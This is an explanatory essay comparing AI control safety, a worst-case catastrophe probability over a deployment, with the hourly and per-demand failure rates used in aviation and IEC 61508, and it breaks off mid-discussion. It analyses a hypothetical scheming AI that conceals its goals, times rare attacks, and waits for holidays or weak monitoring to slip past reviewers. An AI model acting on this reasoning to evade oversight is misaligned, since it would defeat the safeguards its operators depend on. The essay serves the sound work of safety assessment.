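# Converting the safety of a whole AI deployment into failure rates per hour or per action

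## What control safety measures, and what a failure rate measures

AI control is the practice of keeping an AI deployment safe even if the AI intentionally works against the people who run it. Control researchers state their results as a probability over the whole deployment, for example "at most a 1% chance of catastrophe while this model is in use". Engineers in older industries instead set a maximum failure rate for equipment such as a cooling pump, an aircraft system or the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. They measure that rate per hour of operation, or per occasion when the equipment has to act.

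A control result has the form "at most x% over this deployment", and a safety standard has the form "at most y per hour". Anyone comparing the two will want to convert x into y. Whether that is possible depends on what each number measures, and the two quantities differ more than their similar forms suggest.

### The terms of AI control

*How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a post by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, describes control protocols as safety measures "robust to intentional subversion by AI systems". Red teams, testers who play the attacker, test these protocols using stand-in AIs in simulated workplaces. *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (Shlegeris, 2025) treats the AI as a potential insider threat, as a security department treats staff with access, without presuming that it is malicious.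 *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) illustrates different safety arguments with a robber who won't steal a diamond because he is an infant, because he is not inclined to steal, or because he is in jail. Control corresponds to the jail, since it relies on restrictions rather than on the AI being unable or unwilling to cause harm.

Control guards against scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers do not want while appearing to comply. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) count an AI as scheming only if it has objectives its developers did not intend, hides them, and plans towards them over several steps. Earlier writers mostly used the word only for a strategy that a model follows during training. Balesni and colleagues also include models that start scheming only once they are in use, so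 a model with no history of scheming could still start.

A deployment here means a declared period of use of one model, including the number of copies, their tasks, the safeguards and the events that end the period. Each of these affects the risk. Clymer and colleagues also include people. Their example of a deployed system includes millions of copies of GPT-4 and the contractors who review flagged outputs. They also set a "deployment window", and extending it requires a new assessment, much as a nuclear plant operator has to renew a licence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) adds the AI's permissions and the resources it can reach. A model with authority to send payments is therefore a different deployment from the same model without that authority.

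An opportunity is an occasion during a deployment when the AI could attempt harm. For a coding agent, each piece of code it submits might be an opportunity. An attempt is an opportunity when the AI does try to cause harm. An attack policy is a misaligned AI's rule for choosing the opportunities on which it makes an attempt. Possible policies include "never", "every time" and "at random, once in ten thousand opportunities".

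### Control safety as a worst case over the whole period

Control safety is the probability that no catastrophe occurs over the whole deployment, under the worst attack policy considered. In symbols:

control safety = 1 − max over π in Π of P(catastrophe during D | the AI follows π)

Here D is the deployment, π is an attack policy, and Π is the set of attack policies that the testers consider. The formula follows Clymer and colleagues' setup for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In their version, the developer argues that the probability of catastrophe during the deployment window stays below a threshold, such as 0.1%. They define a catastrophe as devastation of a stated severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, that would have been unlikely without the AI's direct involvement.

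Control safety is based on the maximum failure probability across policies because a scheming AI picks its own policy. In an invented deployment, testers consider three policies. An AI that never attempts harm causes a catastrophe with probability 0. One that attempts harm at the first opportunity succeeds 1% of the time, and one that makes a single attempt on a well-chosen occasion succeeds 4% of the time. Control safety is then 96%. The average of the three failure probabilities is about 1.7%, but that would be the risk only if the AI's policy were picked at random. Clymer and colleagues likewise assume that some of the models and users pursue their "best available strategy".

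The "at most 4%" bound depends on which policies the set Π includes, and it could be exceeded if the AI finds a policy that the testers missed. Balesni and colleagues therefore require a red team that is more capable of subverting the safeguards than the AI is, but they know of no reliable way to demonstrate that a red team meets this requirement.

The probability has to cover the whole period because a short test can miss rare attempts at harm that are likely to occur in a long deployment. Suppose an AI attempts harm at random on one opportunity in 10,000. A test with 1,000 opportunities has roughly a 10% chance of containing an attempt, while a deployment with 100,000 is almost certain to contain at least one. Balesni and colleagues describe this possibility as a "rare failure" strategy.

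Control safety is also conditional. It starts from an AI that wants to attack and leaves open how likely such an AI is. Balesni and colleagues split the total risk into three factors:

P(scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

A control result, such as the 0.75% in their invented example, bears only on the last factor. If a model had a 50% chance of being able to scheme, a 10% chance of doing so if able, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did, the total risk would be 0.05%. Few people would defend the 50% or the 10% with confidence. Balesni and colleagues think that arguments about whether a model will scheme are still too immature to support a safety case, and they expect numerical estimates made with current methods to be badly calibrated. Control researchers avoid the problem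 by setting both unknown factors to 1. This gives an upper limit on the risk from scheming, provided the testers have found the worst policy. The limit is not a forecast, because an AI with no wish to do harm could run for years behind safeguards with a poor control result without causing a catastrophe of this kind.

### Concentrated and diffuse harm

The word "catastrophe" in the formula covers both concentrated and diffuse harm. Harm is concentrated when one or a few successful attempts are enough to cause it, as when a forged signature empties a bank account. Diffuse harm builds up from many small bad actions, as when a cashier takes a few coins from the till on every shift, which might close the shop after a few years.

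Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* makes the same distinction for AI, between "concentrated" and "non-concentrated" failures. A concentrated failure, such as an AI switching off its own monitoring, might need only a few actions, while a non-concentrated one, such as spoiling a long research programme, mostly requires the AI to behave badly many times. Redwood Research adds that real cases lie on a spectrum between the two.

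When harm builds up over many actions, it can be measured by counting the bad ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes that effective sabotage of research takes some number Z of bad actions, and argues that an AI with a low enough error rate cannot reach Z before the next round of training. To use invented numbers, if sabotage takes 500 bad actions and the AI takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 1%, about 100 of them are bad, well short of 500. The argument treats every error as the worst action a fully competent adversary could have chosen.

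Diffuse harm does not require an adversary. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that individually acceptable AI outputs can add up to severe harm through repetition, feedback and large numbers of users. AI control deals with the narrower case in which the AI intends the cumulative harm. The definition of control safety also fits diffuse harm, as long as the developer specifies beforehand how much total harm counts as a catastrophe.

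### Failures per hour and failures per demand

A cooling pump in a power plant may run for months without a stop, and its engineers want to know how likely it is to break down while running. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failure per unit of time, given no failure so far. For a very short interval Δt,

h(t) = P(failure between t and t + Δt | no failure before t) / Δt

A machine's hazard rate may change over its life. Pumps may fail more often when they are new, because of manufacturing faults, and when they are old, because of wear, but rarely in between. A failure rate per hour usually averages over these changes. If a fleet of pumps runs for 10 million hours in total and breaks down 40 times, the estimated rate is 4 failures per million hours. If the hazard rate is constant, this average is an estimate of it.

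A relief valve, by contrast, stays shut until the pressure in a vessel passes a set limit, and then it has to open. Engineers measure its failures per demand rather than per hour. The failure probability per demand is the probability that the valve sticks when it should open. If valves of one type fail to open on 3 demands out of 1,000, the figure is 0.003.

Some machines need both a probability of failure per demand and a failure rate over time. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), which compiles figures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separates a pump's failure to start from its failure to run. Starting is a demand, so failure to start has a probability, and the report describes the uncertainty about it with a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1. Running takes time, so failure to run has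 a rate, and the report describes the uncertainty about it with a gamma distribution, which allows any positive value. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, makes a similar division. It measures functions in frequent or continuous use by the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH), and rarely needed ones by the average probability of failure on demand (PFD). Each of its four safety integrity levels corresponds to a band of PFH and a band of PFD.

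### Equipment under stated use, and a contest

A failure rate is a property of equipment under stated conditions of use, so engineers can apply a rate from one plant to another. EG&G Idaho's handbook of component failure rates pools estimates from many nuclear plants into generic figures, per hour and per demand, with upper bounds that reflect how much the plants differed. An analyst can start from the generic figure and correct it with data from a particular plant. The rate does depend on the conditions of use. Ma and colleagues chart the yearly demands on standby pumps separately from those on pumps in regular service, and each edition of their work uses more recent operating data. But because pumps don't choose when to fail, past breakdowns are evidence about future ones once an engineer has specified the type of pump and how the plant uses it.

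Control safety is a property of an attack policy and a set of safeguards together, not of either alone. The measured value changes if a company with weaker monitoring deploys the same model, if reviewers grow tired, or if a more capable model runs behind the same safeguards. A handbook of generic values, like the one EG&G Idaho made for pumps and valves, would have to list pairs of models and safeguards, and each entry would hold only for the tasks and length of time the testers considered.

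More testing also affects the two estimates differently. Another million hours of pump data may raise or lower the estimated failure rate. If a red team adds a policy to the set Π while everything else stays fixed, the maximum can only rise or stay the same, so extra searching can only lower the reported control safety or leave it unchanged. A high control safety figure may therefore reflect strong safeguards or a short search, and readers cannot tell which from the figure alone.

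### Why anyone wants the conversion

People who ask for a rate have good reasons. Two control results of "at most 1%" are hard to compare if one covers ten copies for a month and the other a thousand copies for a year, and a common unit of time would seem to make them comparable. Insurers have to price cover by the year. Regulators need limits that they can apply to many systems, and they want stricter limits for graver harm. Clymer and colleagues point to the risk matrix of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets five grades of likelihood against five of severity, and recommend the same principle for AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies that principle to companies that deploy AI agents, suggesting that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the potential harm is minor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI companies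 often set the level of risk they will accept only implicitly, through their policies and practices. A limit in failures per hour would at least be explicit. Demand for rates is likely to grow, because several legal frameworks include duties to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of an AI. Stix and colleagues list California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among them.

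Engineers also use rates to divide an overall limit on accidents among their possible sources. This works because the total rate of rare failures is very nearly the sum of the rates from separate sources. If a plant may suffer one severe accident in 100,000 years and has ten possible sources, its designers can allow each source one in a million years, or allow one source more and another less. Engineers can also multiply a frequency by a probability of failure per demand. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 30 years and its emergency generator fails to start once in 100 demands. The plant is then left with neither about once in 3,000 years. Ma and colleagues supply both kinds of figure for such calculations in the US regulator's plant risk models. If the same plant gave part of its maintenance planning to an AI agent, its engineers would want a number for the agent that they could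 use in the same calculation.

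## How safety standards turn a lifetime target into an hourly or per-demand budget

Aviation regulators, like control researchers, begin with a statement about a whole lifetime. US rules for large airliners require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is a state caused by one or more faults, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and it is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers on meeting the rule, defines an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. It also defines the term numerically, as an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, or lower.

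The limit loosens by a factor of 100 with each step down in severity. It is 10⁻⁷ per hour for a condition that could kill or seriously injure a small number of passengers, and 10⁻⁵ for one that might cause passengers lesser injuries. An hourly limit helps the manufacturer, which has to design the aircraft before it knows how many it will sell or how long airlines will fly them.

### Where one in a billion comes from

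The figure goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner. As the FAA recounts, the British Civil Aviation Authority in the 1960s took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from hazards in the aircraft's systems, and concluded that all such hazards together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Checking that the probabilities of all the hazards added up to less than this total proved onerous. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

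10⁻⁶ severe accidents per hour × 0.1 from systems ÷ 100 conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each condition

So the inputs were a round accident rate, a rough estimate and an assumption made for convenience. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would reach three times the total allowed for systems, while one with 20 would reach a fifth of it. The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

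Much of that safety comes from requirements that aren't numerical. For example, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. The FAA also warns that meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates the condition can occur. It says its figures are not goals for the accident rate and apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards. It does not currently consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors.

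### From an hourly rate to a lifetime risk

The link between the hourly figure and the lifetime is the hazard rate h(t). Let S(t) be the probability that no failure has occurred by time t. Equipment survives to the end of a further short interval Δt if it has survived until t and then does not fail during the interval:

S(t + Δt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)Δt)

As Δt shrinks, this becomes the differential equation dS/dt = −h(t)S(t). New equipment starts with S(0) = 1, and the solution is S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt). The risk of at least one failure by time T is then

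R(T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

(R stands for risk here, although many textbooks use it for reliability, the chance of surviving.)

If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the integral is λT. When λT is small, the risk is close to λT, so engineers can estimate it by multiplying the rate by the number of hours. When λT is 0.01, the exact risk is 0.00995, and when λT is 0.1, it is 0.095. This approximation always overestimates the risk, and it stops being useful as λT approaches 1, where the exact risk is 0.63.

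Suppose a manufacturer sells 500 aircraft, and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, for a fleet total of 30 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour has λT = 0.03, so there is about a 3% chance that it ever occurs in the fleet. To meet a lifetime target of 1% instead, the manufacturer needs a rate of 0.01 ÷ 30 million, or about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The rate would be the same for 1,000 aircraft over ten years, because it depends only on the total hours.

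The verbal and numerical definitions of "extremely improbable" can conflict for a large fleet. According to *Normalized Average Probability*, an article on the mathematics website MathPages, the original intent was that a given system failure should have less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophic accident in 10 million flight hours, which matches 10⁻⁹ per hour. But on a popular aircraft type that flies 300 million hours, a failure condition at the 10⁻⁹ limit has a 26% chance of occurring, and it is hard to call such an event unanticipated. The FAA therefore treats the hourly figure as only part of the evidence and wants the applicant to show that the condition will not occur in the operational life of all the aircraft that the certificate covers.

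### When the hazard changes during a flight

Most hazards vary over the course of a flight. A fault in the landing gear, for example, may be harmless in cruise. The FAA's method therefore has the manufacturer describe an average flight, including the length of each phase. The manufacturer adds up the hazard over the phases to find the probability of failure on one flight, averages this over all the flights in the relevant period, and divides by the average length of a flight. For components, the method uses the failure rate after early manufacturing faults have shown up and before wear sets in. If a part would wear out within the life of the aircraft, the manufacturer can set a time for replacing it, so that it is replaced while that rate still applies.

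MathPages compares two systems on an aircraft whose flights last ten hours. One has a constant hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The other is dangerous only around take-off, with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the first half-hour and zero afterwards. Each system accumulates a risk of 10⁻⁸ over a flight, so both average 10⁻⁹ per flight hour and have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in 10 million hours. The results match because R(T) depends only on the total area under the hazard curve.

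On an aircraft that makes two-hour flights, the steady system still averages 10⁻⁹ per hour. The take-off system now averages 5 × 10⁻⁹, because the aircraft takes off five times as often in the same number of hours. An hourly figure for the take-off system is therefore valid only for a particular flight length. But anyone who knows the new flight length can correct the figure with one multiplication, so a varying hazard alone does not prevent the conversion.

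Engineers disagree about what to divide by. When a risk exists in only one phase of a flight, the FAA requires manufacturers to divide the probability per flight by one hour instead of by the length of the flight. This gives the take-off system 10⁻⁸ per hour on either aircraft, ten times the limit. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* objects that dividing by the length of the flight serves only to put aircraft with short and long flights on an equal footing, and that the exception for single-phase risks makes US guidance conflict with European guidance. Both sides would calculate the same probability per flight, but on the ten-hour aircraft the choice of denominator determines whether the take-off system passes.

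### Hourly and per-demand budgets in IEC 61508

Under IEC 61508, which applies in any industry, a designer works out how much a safety function has to reduce the risk. This determines the safety integrity level (SIL) it needs, from 1 for the least demanding to 4 for the most. Each SIL has a band for the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which applies to functions that have to act at most once a year, and a band for dangerous failures per hour (PFH), which applies to functions that act more often or run continuously.

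| SIL | Rare demands: PFD | Frequent or continuous use: PFH |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

For continuous use, the conversion works as it does for aircraft. A system that keeps a furnace within safe limits for 20 years runs for about 175,000 hours. If the owner accepts a 1% chance of a dangerous failure in that time, the PFH can be at most 0.01 ÷ 175,000, or 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the band for SIL 3.

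For a function that rarely has to act, the designer also needs to know how often demands arise:

frequency of accidents = frequency of demands × PFD

Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor rises too high once every ten years, and a shutdown system must then prevent the reactor from bursting. The owner accepts a 0.1% chance of a burst during the plant's 25 years, or 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Dividing this by 0.1 demands per year gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is in the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 3. If the pressure rose too high every year, the same lifetime target would require a PFD of 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is in the band for SIL 4. The lifetime risk therefore depends on the demand rate as well as the PFD.

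The PFD depends on how often people test the equipment. A shutdown valve can seize up unnoticed months before anyone needs it. Suppose such hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, and a test every τ hours finds and repairs them. The valve is then out of order for a fraction of about λτ/2 of the time, because a fault arises on average halfway between two tests. With one hidden fault per million hours, yearly testing gives a PFD of about 0.0044 and monthly testing about 0.00037. Of the two, only monthly testing meets the budget of 0.0004 for the reactor with one demand in ten years.

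MathPages makes the same point about aircraft, using a hidden fault that arises seven times in the life of a fleet and leaves the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. If each fault lasts 10 flights before someone repairs it, the fleet makes 70 flights in that state, and if each lasts 10,000 flights, the fleet makes 70,000. The risk of catastrophe is 1,000 times greater in the second case, even though the fault arises equally often.

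The two columns of the table are roughly equivalent at about one demand a year. A function with a PFD of 0.1 and one demand a year fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is close to the upper limit of the hourly band for SIL 1. If demands come much more often than tests, multiplying the demand rate by a PFD calculated from the test interval overestimates the accident rate, because the first demand after a fault reveals the fault. Accidents then cannot be more frequent than dangerous faults, so the designer can use the hourly rate of dangerous faults directly.

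### Design faults and the coming edition

These calculations suit parts that break at random. A design fault, such as a software bug, is present in every copy from the start, and engineers seldom have a credible rate for it. IEC 61508 therefore combines the calculations with required practices for specifying, designing, checking and maintaining a system. Each device has a "systematic capability", a grade for the quality of its design, and a function's SIL cannot exceed the lowest grade among its devices. The standard also sets minimum levels of redundancy, so a single valve might not be acceptable for the reactor even if it is tested monthly.

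Aviation has a similar arrangement. In 1998 a working group raised concerns that methods suited to simple systems might not cover highly integrated electronics and software. Manufacturers now also use what the FAA calls development assurance, a disciplined process for finding errors in requirements, design and implementation.

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still current in October 2026, but a third is close to approval. The International Electrotechnical Commission's vote on Part 1, which contains the general requirements, closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association, an industry group that supports the standard, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). It will distinguish more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that its developers have achieved.

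The new edition also clarifies how the standard applies to AI. The draft scope, on the consultation page *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* from BSI, the British standards body, refers to three classes of software technology. The standard alone would cover class I, while class II would also have to meet a separate technical specification. For class III, safety integrity levels would apply only to the hardware that runs the software. A developer could not assign a SIL to an AI model just by measuring its failure rate and looking it up in the table above.

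### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying a rate by hours, or a PFD by a number of demands, gives the right answer only if something other than the equipment determines how many hours it runs or demands it faces. Timetables determine flight hours, and the weather determines how often pilots meet a strong crosswind. The FAA can therefore publish accepted probabilities for such conditions, including 1 in 100 flights for a crosswind above 20 knots during take-off or landing. Manufacturers can use that figure for an aircraft that has never flown, because the wind does not depend on the aircraft's design.

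Demands must also occur independently of failures in the protection. The FAA puts the frequency of cargo compartment fires at 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. If an extinguishing system fails on 1 fire in 100, uncontrolled fires occur at a rate of 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, within the limit for a catastrophe. But suppose a damaged cable can both start a fire and cut the power to the extinguisher. Fires are then more likely when the extinguisher is out of action, and multiplying the two figures gives too low a rate. If every fire started this way, the true rate would be 100 times higher, even though the extinguisher was just as reliable in routine tests.

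To guard against this, the FAA asks manufacturers to check that the outside condition and the system failure are independent, or to account for any connection. They can do this by tracing cables and power supplies. They do not have to consider a fire timed to start when the extinguisher is broken. A person could plan such a fire, but IEC leaves requirements on malicious acts to separate security standards, except in the hazard and risk analysis.

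Separate units also have to fail nearly independently. Two redundant channels that each fail on one flight in 100,000 will both fail on one flight in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but far more often if they share a power supply or a software error. When a manufacturer cannot show that failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. The formula for R(T) also treats each aircraft's hours as an independent chance of failure, but a defect shared by the whole fleet could cause many failures at once or none for years.

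Finally, past operation has to resemble future operation. The FAA accepts experience with identical or similar systems as support for an assumption, provided the manufacturer allows for differences in design, pattern of use and environment. A valve that lasts ten years in clean water may stick much sooner in salt water, so the engineer can use data from valves in salt water instead. For new kinds of systems without adequate data, manufacturers have to build in extra caution. They can relax some of it once enough aircraft have been in service, for example by inspecting less often.

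## Why dividing by hours fails when the system chooses when to attack

Timetables and the weather determine how often an aircraft meets a hazard, but a scheming AI decides when to attempt harm. Its developer can still work out a valid hourly failure rate for any single attack policy. The difficulty is that control safety requires taking the maximum over all policies.

### One policy, hour by hour

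Suppose an AI follows one known attack policy π through a deployment of T hours. The first catastrophe, if there is one, falls in exactly one of those hours, so the probabilities add up without any approximation:

P(catastrophe during D | π) = q₁(π) + q₂(π) + … + q_T(π)

Here q_t(π) is the probability that the first catastrophe occurs in hour t. An AI might attempt harm at random, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each hour, and succeed in 2% of its attempts. If failed attempts have no consequences, its hazard rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the total risk over 1,000 hours is just under 2%. An engineer could model this AI's failures in the same way as a pump's.

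Research on rare failures of language models often relies on the same kind of multiplication, which is reasonable for models that do not choose when to fail. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes running 90 prompts repeatedly to collect 9,000 responses per model. Multiplying the measured failure probability by the expected number of queries forecasts how many failures will occur in use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and answers one in a million harmfully, which means one harmful answer a day on average.

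To convert failures per query into failures per hour, an engineer also needs to know how many queries arrive per hour, just as the designer of a shutdown system needs a demand rate. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) gives the example of pedestrian-recognition software that fails on one in 1,000 obstacles. That is 0.06 failures an hour in a city, with one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 in the countryside, with one an hour. An engineer can count the pedestrians before the car drives there, but a scheming AI decides how many attempts to make and when, so nobody can count them in advance.

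A developer can also start with a limit on total risk and divide it into hourly limits. *CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating AI risk over time, includes a rule that splits an allowed failure probability δ evenly over T steps and three components of the risk, so each component gets δ/3T at each step. If δ is 1% and there are 1,000 steps, each share is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. A policy that stays within all these limits, even after allowing for errors in the estimates, has a total risk of at most δ, because the chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their chances. The guarantee covers only that policy, so the developer has to check the limits again if the AI switches to another.

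### The maximum of a sum

A developer might try to find the worst case one hour at a time, by taking the highest risk that any policy poses in each hour and adding up the results. In general this gives too high a figure:

max over π of [q₁(π) + … + q_T(π)] ≤ [max over π of q₁(π)] + … + [max over π of q_T(π)]

The inequality holds because no policy is more dangerous in a given hour than the most dangerous policy for that hour. The AI has to follow one policy throughout on the left-hand side, but on the right-hand side it can use a different policy for every hour, as if it had never acted before.

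In a hypothetical three-hour deployment, the AI attacks at most once, with a 4% chance of success no matter when it attacks.

| Attack policy | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt in hour 1 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Attempt in hour 2 | 0% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Attempt in hour 3 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% |

The highest total is 4%, but the highest figures from the three hourly columns add up to 12%. Over T hours, the sum can be up to T times the highest total, because no policy's risk in a single hour exceeds that total. The sum equals the highest total only if one policy is the most dangerous in every hour. A pump has only one "policy", so for pumps the two are always equal, and reliability engineers can simply add up the hourly risks.

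The same problem arises in planning under uncertainty. In a robust Markov decision process, a planner chooses actions while an imagined opponent, called Nature, picks the worst probabilities from a permitted range. In early versions, Nature could pick the worst values in every state independently. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) argues that this makes plans too cautious because it assumes that everything goes wrong at once, which rarely happens. The paper instead lets Nature depart from the expected values at most D times. Setting D to zero removes the uncertainty, and setting it to the number of states restores the earlier model. An AI that can make one attempt resembles Nature with a D of 1, whereas adding up the hourly maxima is like setting D to the number of hours.

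Mannor and colleagues also distinguish a Nature that fixes its departures in advance from one that adapts. Suppose an action leads to one of two states at random and Nature has one departure left. An adaptive Nature can wait to see which state comes up and use the departure there. A scheming AI that watches how its deployment unfolds is an adaptive opponent. Grand-Clément (2026) calls Nature's allowance of departures a "budget of deviation" in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. To find the worst case, the planner keeps track of the current state and how much of the budget Nature has used. For a deployment of fixed length, the planner works backwards from the last step, because a departure used now is unavailable later. The expected harm in hour 500 therefore depends on what the AI did in the first 499 hours and what it could still do afterwards, so no hour has a separate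 worst case that a developer could add to the others.

The limit on attempts needs its own justification. Mannor and colleagues derive theirs by treating departures as independent random events. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of a departure, their formula gives at most five departures with 99% confidence. A scheming AI's attempts are not independent random events, so a developer who assumes a single attempt has to justify that another way, for instance by ending the deployment as soon as anyone detects an attempt.

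### A 0.75% risk in different units

Balesni and colleagues work through a safety case for an AI agent that prepares training data inside an AI company and might deliberately corrupt it. The deployment is hypothetical and lasts one year. The figures are invented, and they say that the example is not meant to be the most realistic. In the example, automated monitoring misses 1% of attacks, and human reviewers fail to recognise 0.5% of the attacks that the monitoring flags. The proportion that goes undetected is

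0.01 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.01495, or 1.495%

Half of these undetected attacks fail because the agent makes mistakes, so about 0.75% of all attacks succeed.

This is a probability per attack. To turn it into a probability for the year, the developer needs to know how many attacks the agent makes. The simplest assumption is one, although repeated attempts would raise the yearly risk. If the agent attacks once and every hour is equally suitable, the risk for the year is 0.75%, whichever hour the agent picks.

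A year has 8,760 hours, and dividing by them gives

0.0075 ÷ 8,760 = 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

This rate is in the SIL 2 band of IEC 61508. Suppose the company instead runs 100 copies of the agent for the same year, and the copies make one attempt in total. They work 876,000 agent-hours, so the rate falls to 8.6 × 10⁻⁹ per agent-hour, which is in the SIL 4 band. With 1,000 copies it would be 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the limit that aviation regulators set for a catastrophic failure condition. Yet the company's chance of ending the year with corrupted data is 0.75% in all three cases. Leaving idle copies running overnight would lower the hourly rate further without reducing that chance.

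An airline that doubles its fleet can expect twice as many accidents but the same rate per flight hour. When AI agents choose when to attack, doubling the deployment leaves the total number of failures the same and halves the hourly rate, so the rate mostly reflects the size of the deployment.

Adding up the worst case for every hour instead overstates the risk. For each hour, the most dangerous policy is to attack in that hour, with a 0.75% chance of success. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the sum is 8,760 × 0.0075 = 65.7. A probability cannot be higher than 1, so an upper bound of 65.7 rules nothing out.

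Dividing by hours can still give a very strict design target. If an attack in any given hour had at most a 0.01 ÷ 8,760 chance of success, whatever had happened before, the total risk could not exceed 1% even if the AI attacked every hour. But the safeguards could then let only one attack in 876,000 succeed, compared with about one in 133 in the example. If the safeguards end the deployment after the first attempt, this target is stricter than necessary, because it allows for 8,759 further attacks that cannot happen.

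The difference between a sum and a maximum also affects how a developer combines different kinds of harm. Balesni and colleagues consider each threat separately and conclude that the overall risk is acceptable if each individual risk is. This would be a mistake for machine faults, because ten independent risks of 0.75% combine to about 7%. But if an AI has only one attempt in total, it has to choose one of the ten threats, and the overall risk is the largest of the ten risks. Their argument therefore relies on a limit on the total number of attempts across all threats.

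### Waiting for a good opportunity

The calculation so far treats every hour as equally suitable for an attack, but in practice protection varies. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory*, a paper on long-running attacks on computer networks, points out that security staff have to fit their work around the business day, while an attacker can act at night or at the busiest time. Suppose attacks on a company succeed 0.1% of the time, except on a one-day holiday, when 20% succeed. Averaged over the year, the chance of success is about 0.15%. Tests at random times would give roughly this figure, but an AI that knows the calendar can wait for the holiday and have a 20% chance.

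Averages work for the shutdown valve on a chemical reactor because pressure surges don't depend on whether the valve has seized up. A human attacker, however, can wait for a better opportunity. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, studied when to act for governments that hold a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon. Using such a resource usually risks revealing it, but the target may also discover a double agent while leaders wait. Leaders therefore have to decide whether to use the resource now or save it for a more important event. Axelrod (2014) adapted the model to attacks on computer networks, where the resource is a way to exploit a weakness. He noted that defenders can also use the model to estimate how high the stakes must be before an attacker acts. Balesni and colleagues expect similar reasoning from a scheming AI, which might pass over a real opportunity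 because success would not be worth the risk of getting caught.

A small model shows how much waiting can matter. Suppose 1% of opportunities are good ones, where an attack succeeds half the time, and on the other 99% it succeeds 0.75% of the time. The AI has one attempt. It recognises a good opportunity when one comes and waits for it, and if none has appeared by the last opportunity, it uses that one. With n opportunities,

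total risk = 0.5 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 0.0075 × 0.99ⁿ

The first term covers the case where at least one good opportunity turns up, and the second the case where none does.

| Number of opportunities | Total risk | Total risk divided by opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 0.55% |
| 100 | 32% | 0.32% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.05% |

From the first row to the last, the total risk rises by a factor of 40, while the risk per opportunity falls by a factor of 25. A regulator who saw only the right-hand column would think the longest deployment was the safest. The safeguards are the same in every row, and an AI that attacked at a random moment would succeed 1.2% of the time in each. The total levels off at 50% because an attack fails half the time even at a good opportunity. With a constant hazard rate, the total would approach 100%.

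The result depends on the three assumptions to different degrees. The assumption that the system uses its last opportunity makes little difference, since without it the risk for ten opportunities would be 4.8% instead of 5.5%.

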